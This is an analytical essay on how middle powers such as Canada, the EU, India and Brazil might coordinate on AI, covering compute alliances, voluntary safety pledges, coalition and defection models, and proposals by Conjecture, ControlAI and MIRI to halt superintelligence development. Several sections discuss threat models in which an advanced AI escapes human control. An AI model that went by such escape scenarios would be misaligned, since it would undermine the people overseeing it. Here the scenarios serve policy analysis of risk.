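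Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, wants the charter to include an AI alliance with members such as Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Each member would keep enough computing power and software at home to run essential services, and share larger computing facilities, research and technical standards with the others. A hospital could move its systems from a Canadian provider to a French one without rebuilding them, and the domestic systems would keep working if the alliance fell apart. Tapscott accepts that the alliance could not force American or Chinese developers to stop anything.

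Canadian and EU leaders launched a "Canada-EU Alliance for the Future" in Montréal. In their joint statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) agreed to align their standards more closely and to work together on cloud services, computing infrastructure, data and AI models. The talks covered much more than technology. BNN Bloomberg's *Carney pursuing 'associate' EU membership* (2026) reports that the two sides are also negotiating a form of associate membership for Canada.

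The summit produced one definite gain in access. Canada will join the EU's supercomputing programme, according to *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026). Canadian researchers and start-ups will be able to use Germany's JUPITER and the EU's other shared machines. Canada and the EU together still cannot match the giant American data centres, as *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026) points out. JUPITER would need about four months to train a single frontier model, and scientists across Europe are competing for time on it. A Canadian university could use it to train a specialised medical model or to study how larger models fail.

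The alliance between Canada and the EU leaves out Japan, South Korea and Australia, which have all joined the American-led Pax Silica. Brookings argues that Japan and South Korea joined despite growing distrust of Washington because middle powers had not built a complementary framework of their own. Canada and the EU could build one by opening their alliance's supercomputing programme and common standards to all three countries. That seems more useful than another statement of shared values, because members would lose something if they left.

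### Do companies now set the terms?

All of this diplomacy may be aimed at the wrong parties. In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Newman (2026), an associate fellow at Chatham House, argues that middle powers have misjudged a contest in which companies are now major players. Newman notes that governments rely on private firms for satellites, intelligence and defence against cyberattacks, and that Nvidia's market value is close to Germany's annual GDP.

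The comparison with GDP exaggerates Nvidia's power. Its market value is what investors would pay for all its future profits, while GDP is what Germany produces in one year. Nvidia also can't tax anyone or pass a law. The events of 2026 are better evidence of the power AI companies have. Anthropic obeyed Washington within hours in June, but could turn down the British institute in September. Frontier developers seem to set the terms for middle powers, but only within limits their own government can change at any time.

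Even the US government has some trouble controlling AI developers. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to remove safeguards from its models, and the government banned the company from federal work. According to Ariga, the American armed forces still kept using Claude in operations against Iran because it was so deeply built into their systems. A middle power that depended on a model as heavily, but had no authority over its developer, would be in a much worse position.

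Companies can also choose which promises to make. Google did not sign the Paris Call, but a few weeks later it signed the Dumfries House Principles, along with Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted these ten principles after King Charles III met developers in Scotland. Competition for signatures gives the drafters of voluntary texts a reason to ask for less.

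The best argument for voluntary texts is that governments sometimes turn them into law. In May 2024 developers promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks with limits on risk. In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice that calls for much more detailed frameworks. Developers can follow the code to comply with the AI Act, which the Commission can now enforce. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to publish such frameworks. A company that signed in Seoul for good publicity could now face penalties for breaking a similar rule.

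Voluntary practices became binding in these cases because a legislature with power over the companies wrote them into law. In military AI, where no such legislature exists, support for the voluntary texts shrank instead. The companies also kept considerable influence over the laws. European and Californian lawmakers mostly required what the leading developers were already doing, and the developers still propose their own risk limits. So Newman may be right that companies write the first draft of the rules, even if governments later make them binding.

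Middle powers can use the Paris Call to help pass their own laws. Canada could pass a law that requires developers to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days, and OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to oppose after promising to share such information. Brazil could add the same deadline to its AI bill without having signed anything in Paris. Neither country would need to wait for the UN framework, and UN negotiators could more easily adopt a deadline already in force in several countries than invent one.

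## Could middle powers stop others from building superintelligence?

The agreements governments have signed so far leave developers free to build ever more capable models. Some campaigners want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites the institute's poll, in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

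The campaigners' main fear is that a superintelligence would escape human control and kill everyone. Experts disagree about how likely this is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

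Middle powers host no frontier developers, so a ban limited to their own territory would achieve very little. They would have to stop companies in the United States and China. Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, have proposed a way for them to try this together.

### The Vassal's Wager

The proposal builds on *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), an attempt to predict what happens if nobody stops the AI race. The paper assumes that AI systems take over most AI research. The country with the best AI then improves it fastest, so its lead grows until that country can overpower all others. The paper predicts that the race ends in one of three ways: one superpower permanently dominates the world, humans lose control of the AI, or a superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader's programme and starts a major war.

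Middle powers acting alone can do little to stop others from building superintelligence. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could delay the superpowers by withholding supplies, but the paper predicts that the superpowers would develop domestic supply chains within "a handful of years". That seems short for replicating ASML's lithography machines, though very capable AI might speed up the work. A few middle powers have nuclear weapons, but a threat to use them would not be very believable, because nobody could say exactly which AI project would trigger their use and the threat could not escalate in small steps.

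The remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes that it wins. The ally would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a war with its rival. It would then have to respect the sovereignty of a country that could no longer resist it. If each of these four conditions had an 80 per cent chance of being met, given the ones before it, the wager would succeed only 41 per cent of the time.

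This makes the wager look worse than it is, because a country that refuses to take sides faces the same risks of war and loss of control. Allying mainly affects how the winner treats the country. Chatham House describes taking a side more favourably, listing access, security and lower costs among the benefits. Forethought suggests ways to keep some bargaining power within an alliance, such as building the factories, robots and batteries that powerful AI would need.

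The argument also depends on AI research speeding up as the model assumes. If progress levels off first, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* says the outcome is much harder to predict. Middle powers could still lose influence as foreign companies automate their economies, but they would have more time to respond.

### How the coalition would work

Conjecture and ControlAI conclude that most middle powers should try to prevent anyone, including their allies, from building superintelligence. The agreement they propose could start without either superpower.

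Members would define red lines, or kinds of AI research that nobody may do outside an international inspection system, and set in advance the penalty for crossing each one. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally full economic isolation. All members would act at the same time, so that a superpower would know what to expect and could not single out whichever country moved first.

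As a last resort, the agreement would treat the most dangerous research as a threat comparable to an armed attack and recognise a right of self-defence against it. Conjecture and ControlAI hope economic and diplomatic pressure would be enough if the coalition formed early.

Members would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. The import restrictions would hurt members from the first day. If the United States and China stayed out, members would be choosing to give up most of the best AI services. When they lost Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, they could still use the alternatives. Under this agreement, they might have to rely for years on their own models and whatever open weights the rules allowed.

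Conjecture and ControlAI expect the coalition to grow through network effects, because each new member makes it more costly for others to stay out. Suppose a country sells $30 billion of affected goods a year to members and $70 billion to non-members, and would lose whichever market it did not side with. On trade alone, it would stay out until members bought more than half of those goods. Suppliers of AI chips are far from that point, since most of the chips end up in the United States.

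In the final stage, the superpowers themselves would join the coalition. If it were large enough, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last country outside would be isolated.

### Who could bring the agreement into force?

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world output and world population. Until then, governments could show they were willing to join without yet bearing the burdens of membership or provoking a superpower.

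Upstox, an Indian broker, reports IMF estimates from April 2026 that put India's output at $4.15 trillion and Brazil's at $2.64 trillion. The EU's output is about $23 trillion and the world's is about $125 trillion. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* puts India's population at 1.47 billion and Brazil's at 213 million. The EU has about 450 million people. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reports a UN projection of 8.30 billion people worldwide in July 2026.

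| Signatories | Share of world output | Share of world population | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU alone | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, India and Brazil | 24% | 26% | Yes |

The EU alone fails both tests, narrowly on output and by a wide margin on population. With India it passes both, even without Brazil.

These shares use market exchange rates. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) weights economies by purchasing power for much of its analysis, which gives countries with low prices a larger share. On that measure, the EU's share of world output falls to roughly 14 per cent and India's rises to more than 8 per cent, but Brazil, India and the EU together still produce about a quarter of the total.

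India would be very hard to replace. Without it, the EU would need Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, the six most populous countries left after excluding the superpowers and Russia. The first five alone would leave it about 40 million people short. The EU is almost as important for the output test, because the UK, Japan, India and Brazil together have only about 12 per cent of world output.

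India's record suggests it would be hard to recruit. It voted against the UN's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons and is not listed as a signatory of the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models. It also belongs to Pax Silica, and its software companies depend on American clients. The EU would have difficulty too, since all 27 governments would normally have to agree to a sanctions policy like this one.

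Passing the threshold would not make the coalition strong. The United States and China together would still have about 43 per cent of world output. The EU would bring ASML and Zeiss, but the agreement could take effect without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, which supply most of the other inputs that chipmakers would struggle to replace.

### MIRI's draft and the role it leaves to others

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that starts with the superpowers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) states the agreement's premise that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause might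 gain a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up. That developer would probably be in a middle power, so the draft has to cover middle powers too.

The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Countries would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years at full speed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

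Limits on computing power alone would not work for long, because better methods cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a developer four years from now could match a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today with about an eightieth of the computing power. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some AI research as well, and expect the halt might have to last for decades.

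Middle powers would have to give up some of their own AI projects. South Korea's A.X K1 used about twice the permitted amount of training compute and Switzerland's Apertus about six times, so neither country could train a successor of the same size. They could keep using existing models and adapt them with up to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which should be enough to support many local languages.

They would also have little say in how the agreement worked:

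| Matter | United States and China | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | Founding members | Can join if the Council expands |
| Rules proposed by the technical body | Each has a veto | No vote |
| Amendments | Take effect when the Council agrees | Can make recommendations |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Both must approve | Can request them |
| Regular budget | Council members pay | No assessed contribution |

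Scher and colleagues expect the Council might admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands could make a good case for a seat, and it should probably insist on one before signing. A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. For the Dutch, that could mean giving up part of their most valuable industry.

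MIRI acknowledges that smaller countries may hesitate to join a coalition because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies. It proposes to attract them with technical help and access to the coalition's computing clusters, and to penalise those that stay out by banning imports of their AI services and cutting off their access to chips.

The two plans could work together. Conjecture and ControlAI cite MIRI's articles on chips, training and research as an example of the inspection system they want everyone to join. MIRI describes what countries would have to accept, and the middle-power proposal offers a way to press the superpowers into accepting it. Brazil and India would give up some freedom under either plan, but as founders of the coalition they would help write its terms.

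### Would governments pay the price?

Leicht calls the Conjecture and ControlAI proposal "admirably honest" about what it would take to stop the superpowers, but considers it impossible to sell, partly because it offers "great rewards for defection". The United States could threaten tariffs on German cars while offering India better access to chips, and would need to win over only one of the two countries to break the coalition.

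One of the proposal's authors conceded that the first version did not deal with this, and suggested heavy penalties for members that left. Such penalties would also make governments more reluctant to join. The author relied more on leaders' convictions, arguing that they would be hard to tempt if they believed that even the best outcome of the race would end their state's independence. That may be true of a particular leader, but an embargo would have to survive elections in many countries, which could bring in leaders who don't share that belief.

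Leicht also objects that members would spend scarce resources for the benefit of the whole world. Conjecture and ControlAI reply that the danger threatens each member directly. On their assumptions, joining can be worth the cost even for a government that cares only about its own citizens. Suppose Germany believed there was a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and that its membership would raise the chance of preventing it by one percentage point. Joining would then cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, avoiding 84,000 expected deaths in a population of 84 million. If membership cost 2 per cent of output for a year, or $109 billion, Germany would pay about $1.3 million per life saved. Ten years of such spending would raise the cost to $13 million per life, close to the value American regulators use when assessing safety rules.

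These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the beliefs behind them. A government that put the risk at 0.1 per cent would be paying a hundred times as much per life. It could also hope that other countries would secure a ban, since a successful one would protect Germany whether or not it had joined. So Leicht is right that the proposal is politically difficult, but wrong to treat it as a sacrifice of the national interest if the danger is as great as its supporters think.

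ControlAI has tried to create the necessary conviction by talking to legislators. ControlAI (2026) reports that it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, and that more than 110 in the UK had recognised superintelligence as a national security threat. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 11 British MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment to create binding powers for catastrophic AI risks. This is progress for a small organisation, but signing a statement commits an MP to far less than backing an embargo on the United States would. Support also seems thinner elsewhere. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany names only one supporter.

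Leicht thinks that if the plan became public, Americans would see it as an attempt to regulate their economy without asking their voters, and would resist other safety agreements too. But the coalition could not stay quiet for long, because red lines only deter those who know about them. ControlAI has also tried to win Americans over directly. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, its founder, Miotti (2026), asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and lead an international agreement. He points to American supporters as different as Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

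The hardest objection may be timing. If leaders in Washington or Beijing thought they were two to five years from superintelligence, they might accept enormous economic losses for the chance to win. One of the proposal's authors agreed that this was reasonable and said it was why the plan went beyond economic penalties, but still hoped an embargo could slow the superpowers and give members time to strengthen their deterrence. That period would be the most dangerous for everyone, because the coalition would be threatening states that thought they were close to winning. Leicht warns that even without such a plan, frightened middle powers might try to halt AI development, which would be "economically suicidal" for them and could destabilise the world.

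### Does concern in Washington and Beijing change the odds?

Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither superpower was worried enough to agree to a halt. By June 2026 concern had grown, at least in Washington, where the government had begun to treat the most capable models as a security risk. Whether that makes a halt more likely depends on how leaders weigh winning the race against stopping it.

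*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to stop if it could be sure that the other would too. The table gives invented values for one superpower:

| | The other stops | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **It stops** | 10 | 0 |
| **It races** | 7 | 3 |

With these values, it should stop if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to stop. If its leaders came to fear that even a winner would probably lose control, they might value winning at 4 instead of 7, and that threshold would fall to 33 per cent. Penalties from a middle-power coalition could also lower the threshold. If they took two points off both results of racing in the original table, it would fall to 17 per cent.

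But if its leaders valued winning at 12, more than a joint halt, they would race whatever the other side did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which inspections alone can't solve. Supporters of racing think this is the real situation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Alibaba's plan to spend over $53 billion toward superintelligence as a reason not to stop.

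Fear of losing control could therefore make governments more inclined to support a halt, while fear of a rival's weapons could make them more inclined to try to win. The American measures of 2026 mostly reflect the second fear. After Claude Mythos Preview showed how well it could hack, the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of models before release, and later cut off foreigners from Fable 5. Neither measure limits how capable a model an American company may build. Miotti conceded in June that there was "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation". In Beijing, officials' discussions about restricting exports of Chinese models also concern who may use them, not whether companies should stop building them.

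The early stages of MIRI's plan offer a better test of whether the US and China are moving towards a halt. The two governments would set up a hotline on AI, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, and tell each other before very large training runs. They already agreed in 2024 to limit AI's control over nuclear weapons. Telling each other about training runs would be a much stronger sign than another speech about risk, because each side would be giving its rival useful information.

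If both superpowers decided to stop, middle powers would no longer need to coerce them and could help them trust each other. Scher and colleagues mention the option of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could seize it if its owner broke the agreement. Both sides might accept India or Brazil as hosts. A coalition of middle powers would have the most influence if only one superpower wanted to stop, because that superpower could join it and add the economic weight the middle powers lack.

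## What keeps a coalition together under outside pressure?

A superpower can break a coalition by persuading one important member to leave. As guywj points out, pooled chokepoints and a $500 billion joint model both have this weakness.

Coalitions also suffer from free-riding, which means benefiting from what a group achieves without helping to pay for it. If European countries funded an open model that held down the price of AI, Brazilian companies would pay the lower price too. Defection goes further than free-riding, because a member abandons the common position in return for a separate deal or to escape pressure.

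### When is a separate deal worth taking?

A simple model with invented numbers shows why a coalition can fail even when every member would gain from it. Suppose five countries bargain together for access to frontier models. Each gains 10 if all five stay, and nothing if anyone leaves. Each country that stays also loses 2 to retaliation, whether or not the coalition succeeds. Each thinks every other member has a 90 per cent chance of staying, independently of the rest.

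The chance that the other four all stay is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66 per cent. Staying is therefore worth 10 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> − 2 = 4.56. If Washington offers one member a separate deal worth 5, that member should take it. If leaving carried a penalty of 1, the deal would be worth only 4 and the member should stay.

The offer is cheap for what it destroys. A successful coalition would have left its members better off by 8 each, or 40 in total, and a deal worth 5 to one of them is enough to prevent that. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the choice:

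| Assumption changed | Value of staying | Does a deal worth 5 win? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.56 | Yes |
| Each other member is 92 per cent likely to stay | 5.16 | No |
| Each other member is 80 per cent likely to stay | 2.10 | Yes |
| The coalition has three members | 6.10 | No |
| The coalition has ten members | 1.87 | Yes |
| The coalition succeeds if any four of the five stay | 7.48 | No |

A coalition under outside pressure depends heavily on trust between its members. A rumour that Canada is negotiating alone could damage it as much as a better American offer to Germany.

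A coalition is also harder to hold together when countries outside it share its gains. Suppose four members are enough for success, and a country that leaves still gets the 10 if the others succeed. Because it also avoids retaliation, leaving is worth 6.56 even without an American offer. An offer worth just 1 would raise that to 7.56, slightly more than the value of staying. Access to a joint model should therefore hold a group together better than lower AI prices or a halt to superintelligence, because members can keep outsiders from using the model but can't keep them from benefiting from the other two.

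The model leaves out several things. Governments watch each other, so one departure makes the next more likely, and members with similar interests may all leave at once. Some departures also matter more than others. The coalition could lose ASML's machines if the Netherlands left, while a small country's exit might change little. Governments deal with each other for decades, so others may punish a defector in later negotiations. The model also assumes Washington will keep its side of the separate deal.

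### Which decisions can the EU take without every member?

The EU has faced these problems for decades, and how it handles them depends on the subject. Many decisions need a qualified majority, which The Perspective (2026) gives as at least 55 per cent of member states (15 of the 27) with 65 per cent of the population.

| Decision | Who must agree | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Single-market laws and most trade measures | A qualified majority | The AI Act |
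| The long-term budget | All 27 governments | EU money for the second phase of the gigafactories |
| Foreign policy, including the decision to impose sanctions | Normally all 27 | An embargo on a country building superintelligence |
| Export licences for sensitive technology | The exporter's own government | ASML's chipmaking machines |

The United States would gain little by winning over one government on a matter in the first row, because the others could outvote it. But one government can block a decision on the budget or sanctions. Brookings adds that new sources of EU revenue need national ratification as well as unanimity, which makes large joint borrowing for AI especially hard.

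Export licences remain national because they are partly a matter of defence. EU law contains a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but national authorities issue the licences and can add their own items. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and governments want to decide for themselves which foreign armies and companies get sensitive equipment. So when the US government wanted to restrict ASML's sales to China, it had to persuade only the Dutch government. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Geo Economic Instruments of the European Union* described proposals for common export controls as still at an early stage in 2024.

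The EU also holds together because leaving it is expensive. A government that loses a vote on tariffs does not give up the single market in response. The UK is the only member state that has left. A new coalition formed only to govern AI would at first have no comparable economic tie between its members.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

In 2023 the EU adopted a law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, for resisting the kind of pressure that breaks up coalitions. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument* traces the idea to American tariffs and sanctions threats during Trump's first term. The immediate cause was China's economic retaliation against Lithuania in 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office.

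The Commission first has four months to investigate suspected coercion. Member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion exists, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs adopt new trade tool to defend EU from economic blackmail*. If it does, the EU tries to persuade the other country to stop. If talks fail, the Commission can propose countermeasures, which also need a qualified majority. Euronews (2026) reports that these can cover services, investment, public contracts and intellectual property as well as tariffs.

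The possible measures also include export licences (Council announcement republished by IEU Monitoring, 2023). In principle, the EU could therefore restrict exports of chipmaking machines as a bloc, although the Dutch normally make this decision. This would give a European threat much more weight, and to stop it Washington would have to win over enough governments to block a majority.

The instrument is slow, however. Its first two stages can take more than six months, while the ban on Fable 5 lasted 19 days. The German research institute SWP (2026) thought member states could speed up these stages if they had the political will.

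The June order might not have counted as coercion anyway. The EU's anti-coercion law covers trade or investment measures that a foreign government uses to push the EU or a member state into a particular choice. The United States cut off Europeans' access without demanding anything from them. The law would apply more clearly if the United States offered to restore access in return for weaker enforcement of the AI Act.

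In January 2026, the EU had a much clearer case. President Trump announced a 10 per cent tariff on eight European countries, which would rise to 25 per cent in June and remain until they agreed to the sale of Greenland. Fortune (2026) reported that President Macron would ask the EU to activate the instrument. Ignacio García Bercero, a former EU trade negotiator, told DW that the tariff threat was "the clearest possible case of coercion". Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argued that even starting the process would show that the EU was united.

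Trump withdrew the threat before the EU used the instrument. It is hard to know how much the possibility of European retaliation contributed, since EU leaders were also considering reviving tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. The EU had never used the instrument when the crisis began. In November, Zurstrassen and Schaupp still thought the main question was whether member states could agree to use it (*Europe needs new trade tools*, 2026).

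The qualified-majority rule helps explain the hesitation. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* examined 27 public cases of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The countries directly targeted or especially exposed never made up a qualified majority. The broadest case involved seven states, and 12 of the EU's 27 members did not appear in the data. Six of the eight countries in Trump's Greenland announcement belong to the EU, with about 43 per cent of its population. Even if all six had voted for action, they would have needed nine more governments to risk retaliation on their behalf.

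GTPO proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion exists, while governments keep control over the response. This would give governments one less chance to stall, but those afraid of retaliation could still refuse to approve the countermeasures the Commission proposed. To reduce that fear, GTPO also proposes sharing the costs that fall on a targeted country. If the United States put tariffs on Dutch goods, for example, the other members could compensate Dutch exporters. The Commission has announced a solidarity mechanism of this kind for December 2026.

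Wolf's *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* recommends coordinating countermeasures with close trading partners as well. That would matter most for a coalition that included Canada or Japan, because the EU's law protects only the EU and its member states.

### What did separate deals deliver?

Three likely coalition members have already signed technology agreements with the United States. None of them broke up an existing coalition, but they show what Washington offers an ally that negotiates alone. The agreements with Japan and South Korea accompanied much larger bargains over trade:

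| Country | Technology agreement | What the country offered | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | September 2025 | Sites for data centres and cooperation on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power | About £31 billion of investment pledged by American technology companies |
| Japan | October 2025 | Cooperation on AI and other technologies, and $550 billion of investment in the United States under the trade deal | Joint research, and tariffs of 15 per cent on most goods instead of a threatened 25 per cent |
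| South Korea | October 2025 | Cooperation on AI and other technologies, and $350 billion of investment under the trade deal | Joint research, and tariffs of 15 per cent instead of 25 per cent |

The agreements brought the United States investment, customers for its AI companies and support for its preferred technical standards. The allies got lower tariffs than they had feared, and Britain also got new data centres. But the technology agreements did not guarantee access to frontier models, and all three countries lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

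The terms also proved easy to reopen. The British agreement would take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal, so the United States could hold it up over food standards. In January 2026, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean goods back to 25 per cent because the country's parliament had not yet passed a law to carry out the trade deal.

The United Arab Emirates made a larger bargain. According to Chatham House, it gave up its hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI. It used its capital and energy to win good terms, and the United States gained investment that strengthens its lead. Few other countries have as much money and spare energy to offer.

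A separate deal is worth less if it may not last. In the five-country model, a deal worth 5 falls to 4 if the country thinks the deal has only an 80 per cent chance of holding and would leave it with nothing if it failed. Staying in the coalition is worth 4.56, so it is the better choice even without an exit penalty. Washington may be making its next offer less tempting by reopening its agreements.

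### How can members bind themselves?

A commitment device makes a party lose something if it later breaks a promise. Leicht suggests that members of a joint AI project hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure access in advance, in a form they could not take back if they defected.

Paying in advance mainly protects the other members. If Germany left a project after paying for its data centres, the remaining members could keep using them. The coalition would then be closer to the case in the table where four members out of five are enough, and Washington would gain less from buying one off. Paying in advance does not by itself give a member a reason to stay, because the money is spent whether it stays or leaves.

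Leicht's second device, equity, does give members a reason to stay. Each government would own a share of the developer and lose it by leaving early. But equity alone would probably not keep Germany in the coalition, because the shares would be worth least in the early years, when the project had produced little and American pressure might be strongest. Suppose Germany had paid $50 billion for its stake, but investors saw only a one-in-five chance that the project would ever be worth what it cost. The stake might then be worth about $10 billion. An extra 10 per cent American tariff on Germany's goods exports to the United States, which total about €160 billion, would cost exporters and buyers roughly €16 billion a year.

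A large enough penalty for leaving can keep members in a coalition, but it also discourages countries from joining. If a government sees a 30 per cent chance that an election or crisis will force it to leave, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 raises its expected cost from 0.3 to 3, which might be more than it hoped to gain by joining. Penalties are also hard to collect from a sovereign state, so members would do better to deposit the money at the start.

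Brookings prefers to tie members together through purchasing. Hospitals, grid operators and armed forces would sign long-term contracts for the coalition's products, and suppliers from each member country could compete in the others' markets. A country that left would lose those customers along with its access to subsidised compute and shared models. Contracts also give companies and workers a reason to lobby against leaving, which a payment between finance ministries would not do.

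Brookings notes that Airbus had its own capital, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and airlines with binding orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, was by contrast a standards association with little capital and no product for which any one party was responsible, so a government that lost interest had very little to lose by drifting away.

The Brookings proposal would let members keep their own partnerships with American and Chinese companies, as long as they did not divert shared assets or undermine the coalition's security. Japan could then accept an American data centre without choosing between Washington and the group. This makes members less likely to defect, but it also leaves Washington with more ways to pressure them individually.

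Starting with a small group helps too. With three members instead of five, staying is worth 6.10 if success still brings 10 each, so the group can resist a deal worth 5 without any penalty. A smaller group would have less to bargain with, but it would still resist the same offer if success brought each member more than about 8.6. Brookings suggests starting with a few governments and companies around Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors to develop models for robots and factories. Leicht would charge later members more, which gives hesitant countries a reason to join early.

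Pooling chokepoints first, as guywj suggests, is also risky. If the attempt failed, Washington would learn which members were easiest to win over, and the others would be less willing to trust those members with $500 billion.

### Would more cut-offs strengthen the coalition?

The columnist Gideon Rachman doubts that middle powers can act together. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), published days after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen, he warned that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

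In the model, greater dependence would make retaliation more harmful. If the harm were 3 instead of 2, staying would be worth only 3.56, and even an exit penalty of 1 would not stop a member from taking the separate deal. But dependence also gives countries more to gain from acting together. If the value of success also rose to 12, staying would be worth 4.87, and the same penalty would be enough to keep the member in. Rachman's warning is a strong reason to expect pressure to work, especially on countries that rely on American troops, but it doesn't show that a coalition is bound to fail.

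Leicht doubts that the UK, Japan or South Korea would reliably join a frontier project now, but thinks this could change "after another Fable episode or two". Repeated cut-offs would make American promises less valuable and a joint alternative more valuable. They would also give each government more reason to believe the others were serious. Judging by the model, that belief can matter as much as money.

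Middle powers have shown some signs of cooperating since June. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) found that middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate. Canada and the EU launched their alliance the same month. In November, two American allies looked beyond Washington as Trump tried to reorganise world politics around the great powers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As Trump courts Xi and Putin, middle powers make their own moves* (2026).

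But a country that is cut off may first seek an exemption, as Britain did in June. The EU joined Pax Silica while Fable 5 was still unavailable, and Japan, South Korea and the UK signed another American text in November. Washington may also make it harder to belong to both camps. Brookings points out that the draft State Department letter against "duplicative initiatives" does not mention China, so officials could use the same wording against a purely European and Japanese project. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

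The EU's history suggests that governments under outside pressure agree to create institutions more readily than they agree to use them. China's treatment of Lithuania led the EU to adopt a new law within two years, but too few governments supported using it in response to the threat over Greenland.

The June order also applied to every ally at once, which gave them a common grievance. A selective order would be a harder test of a coalition. If Washington exempted Britain and Japan from the start, their governments would have to decide whether to risk their own access to support countries that had lost theirs.
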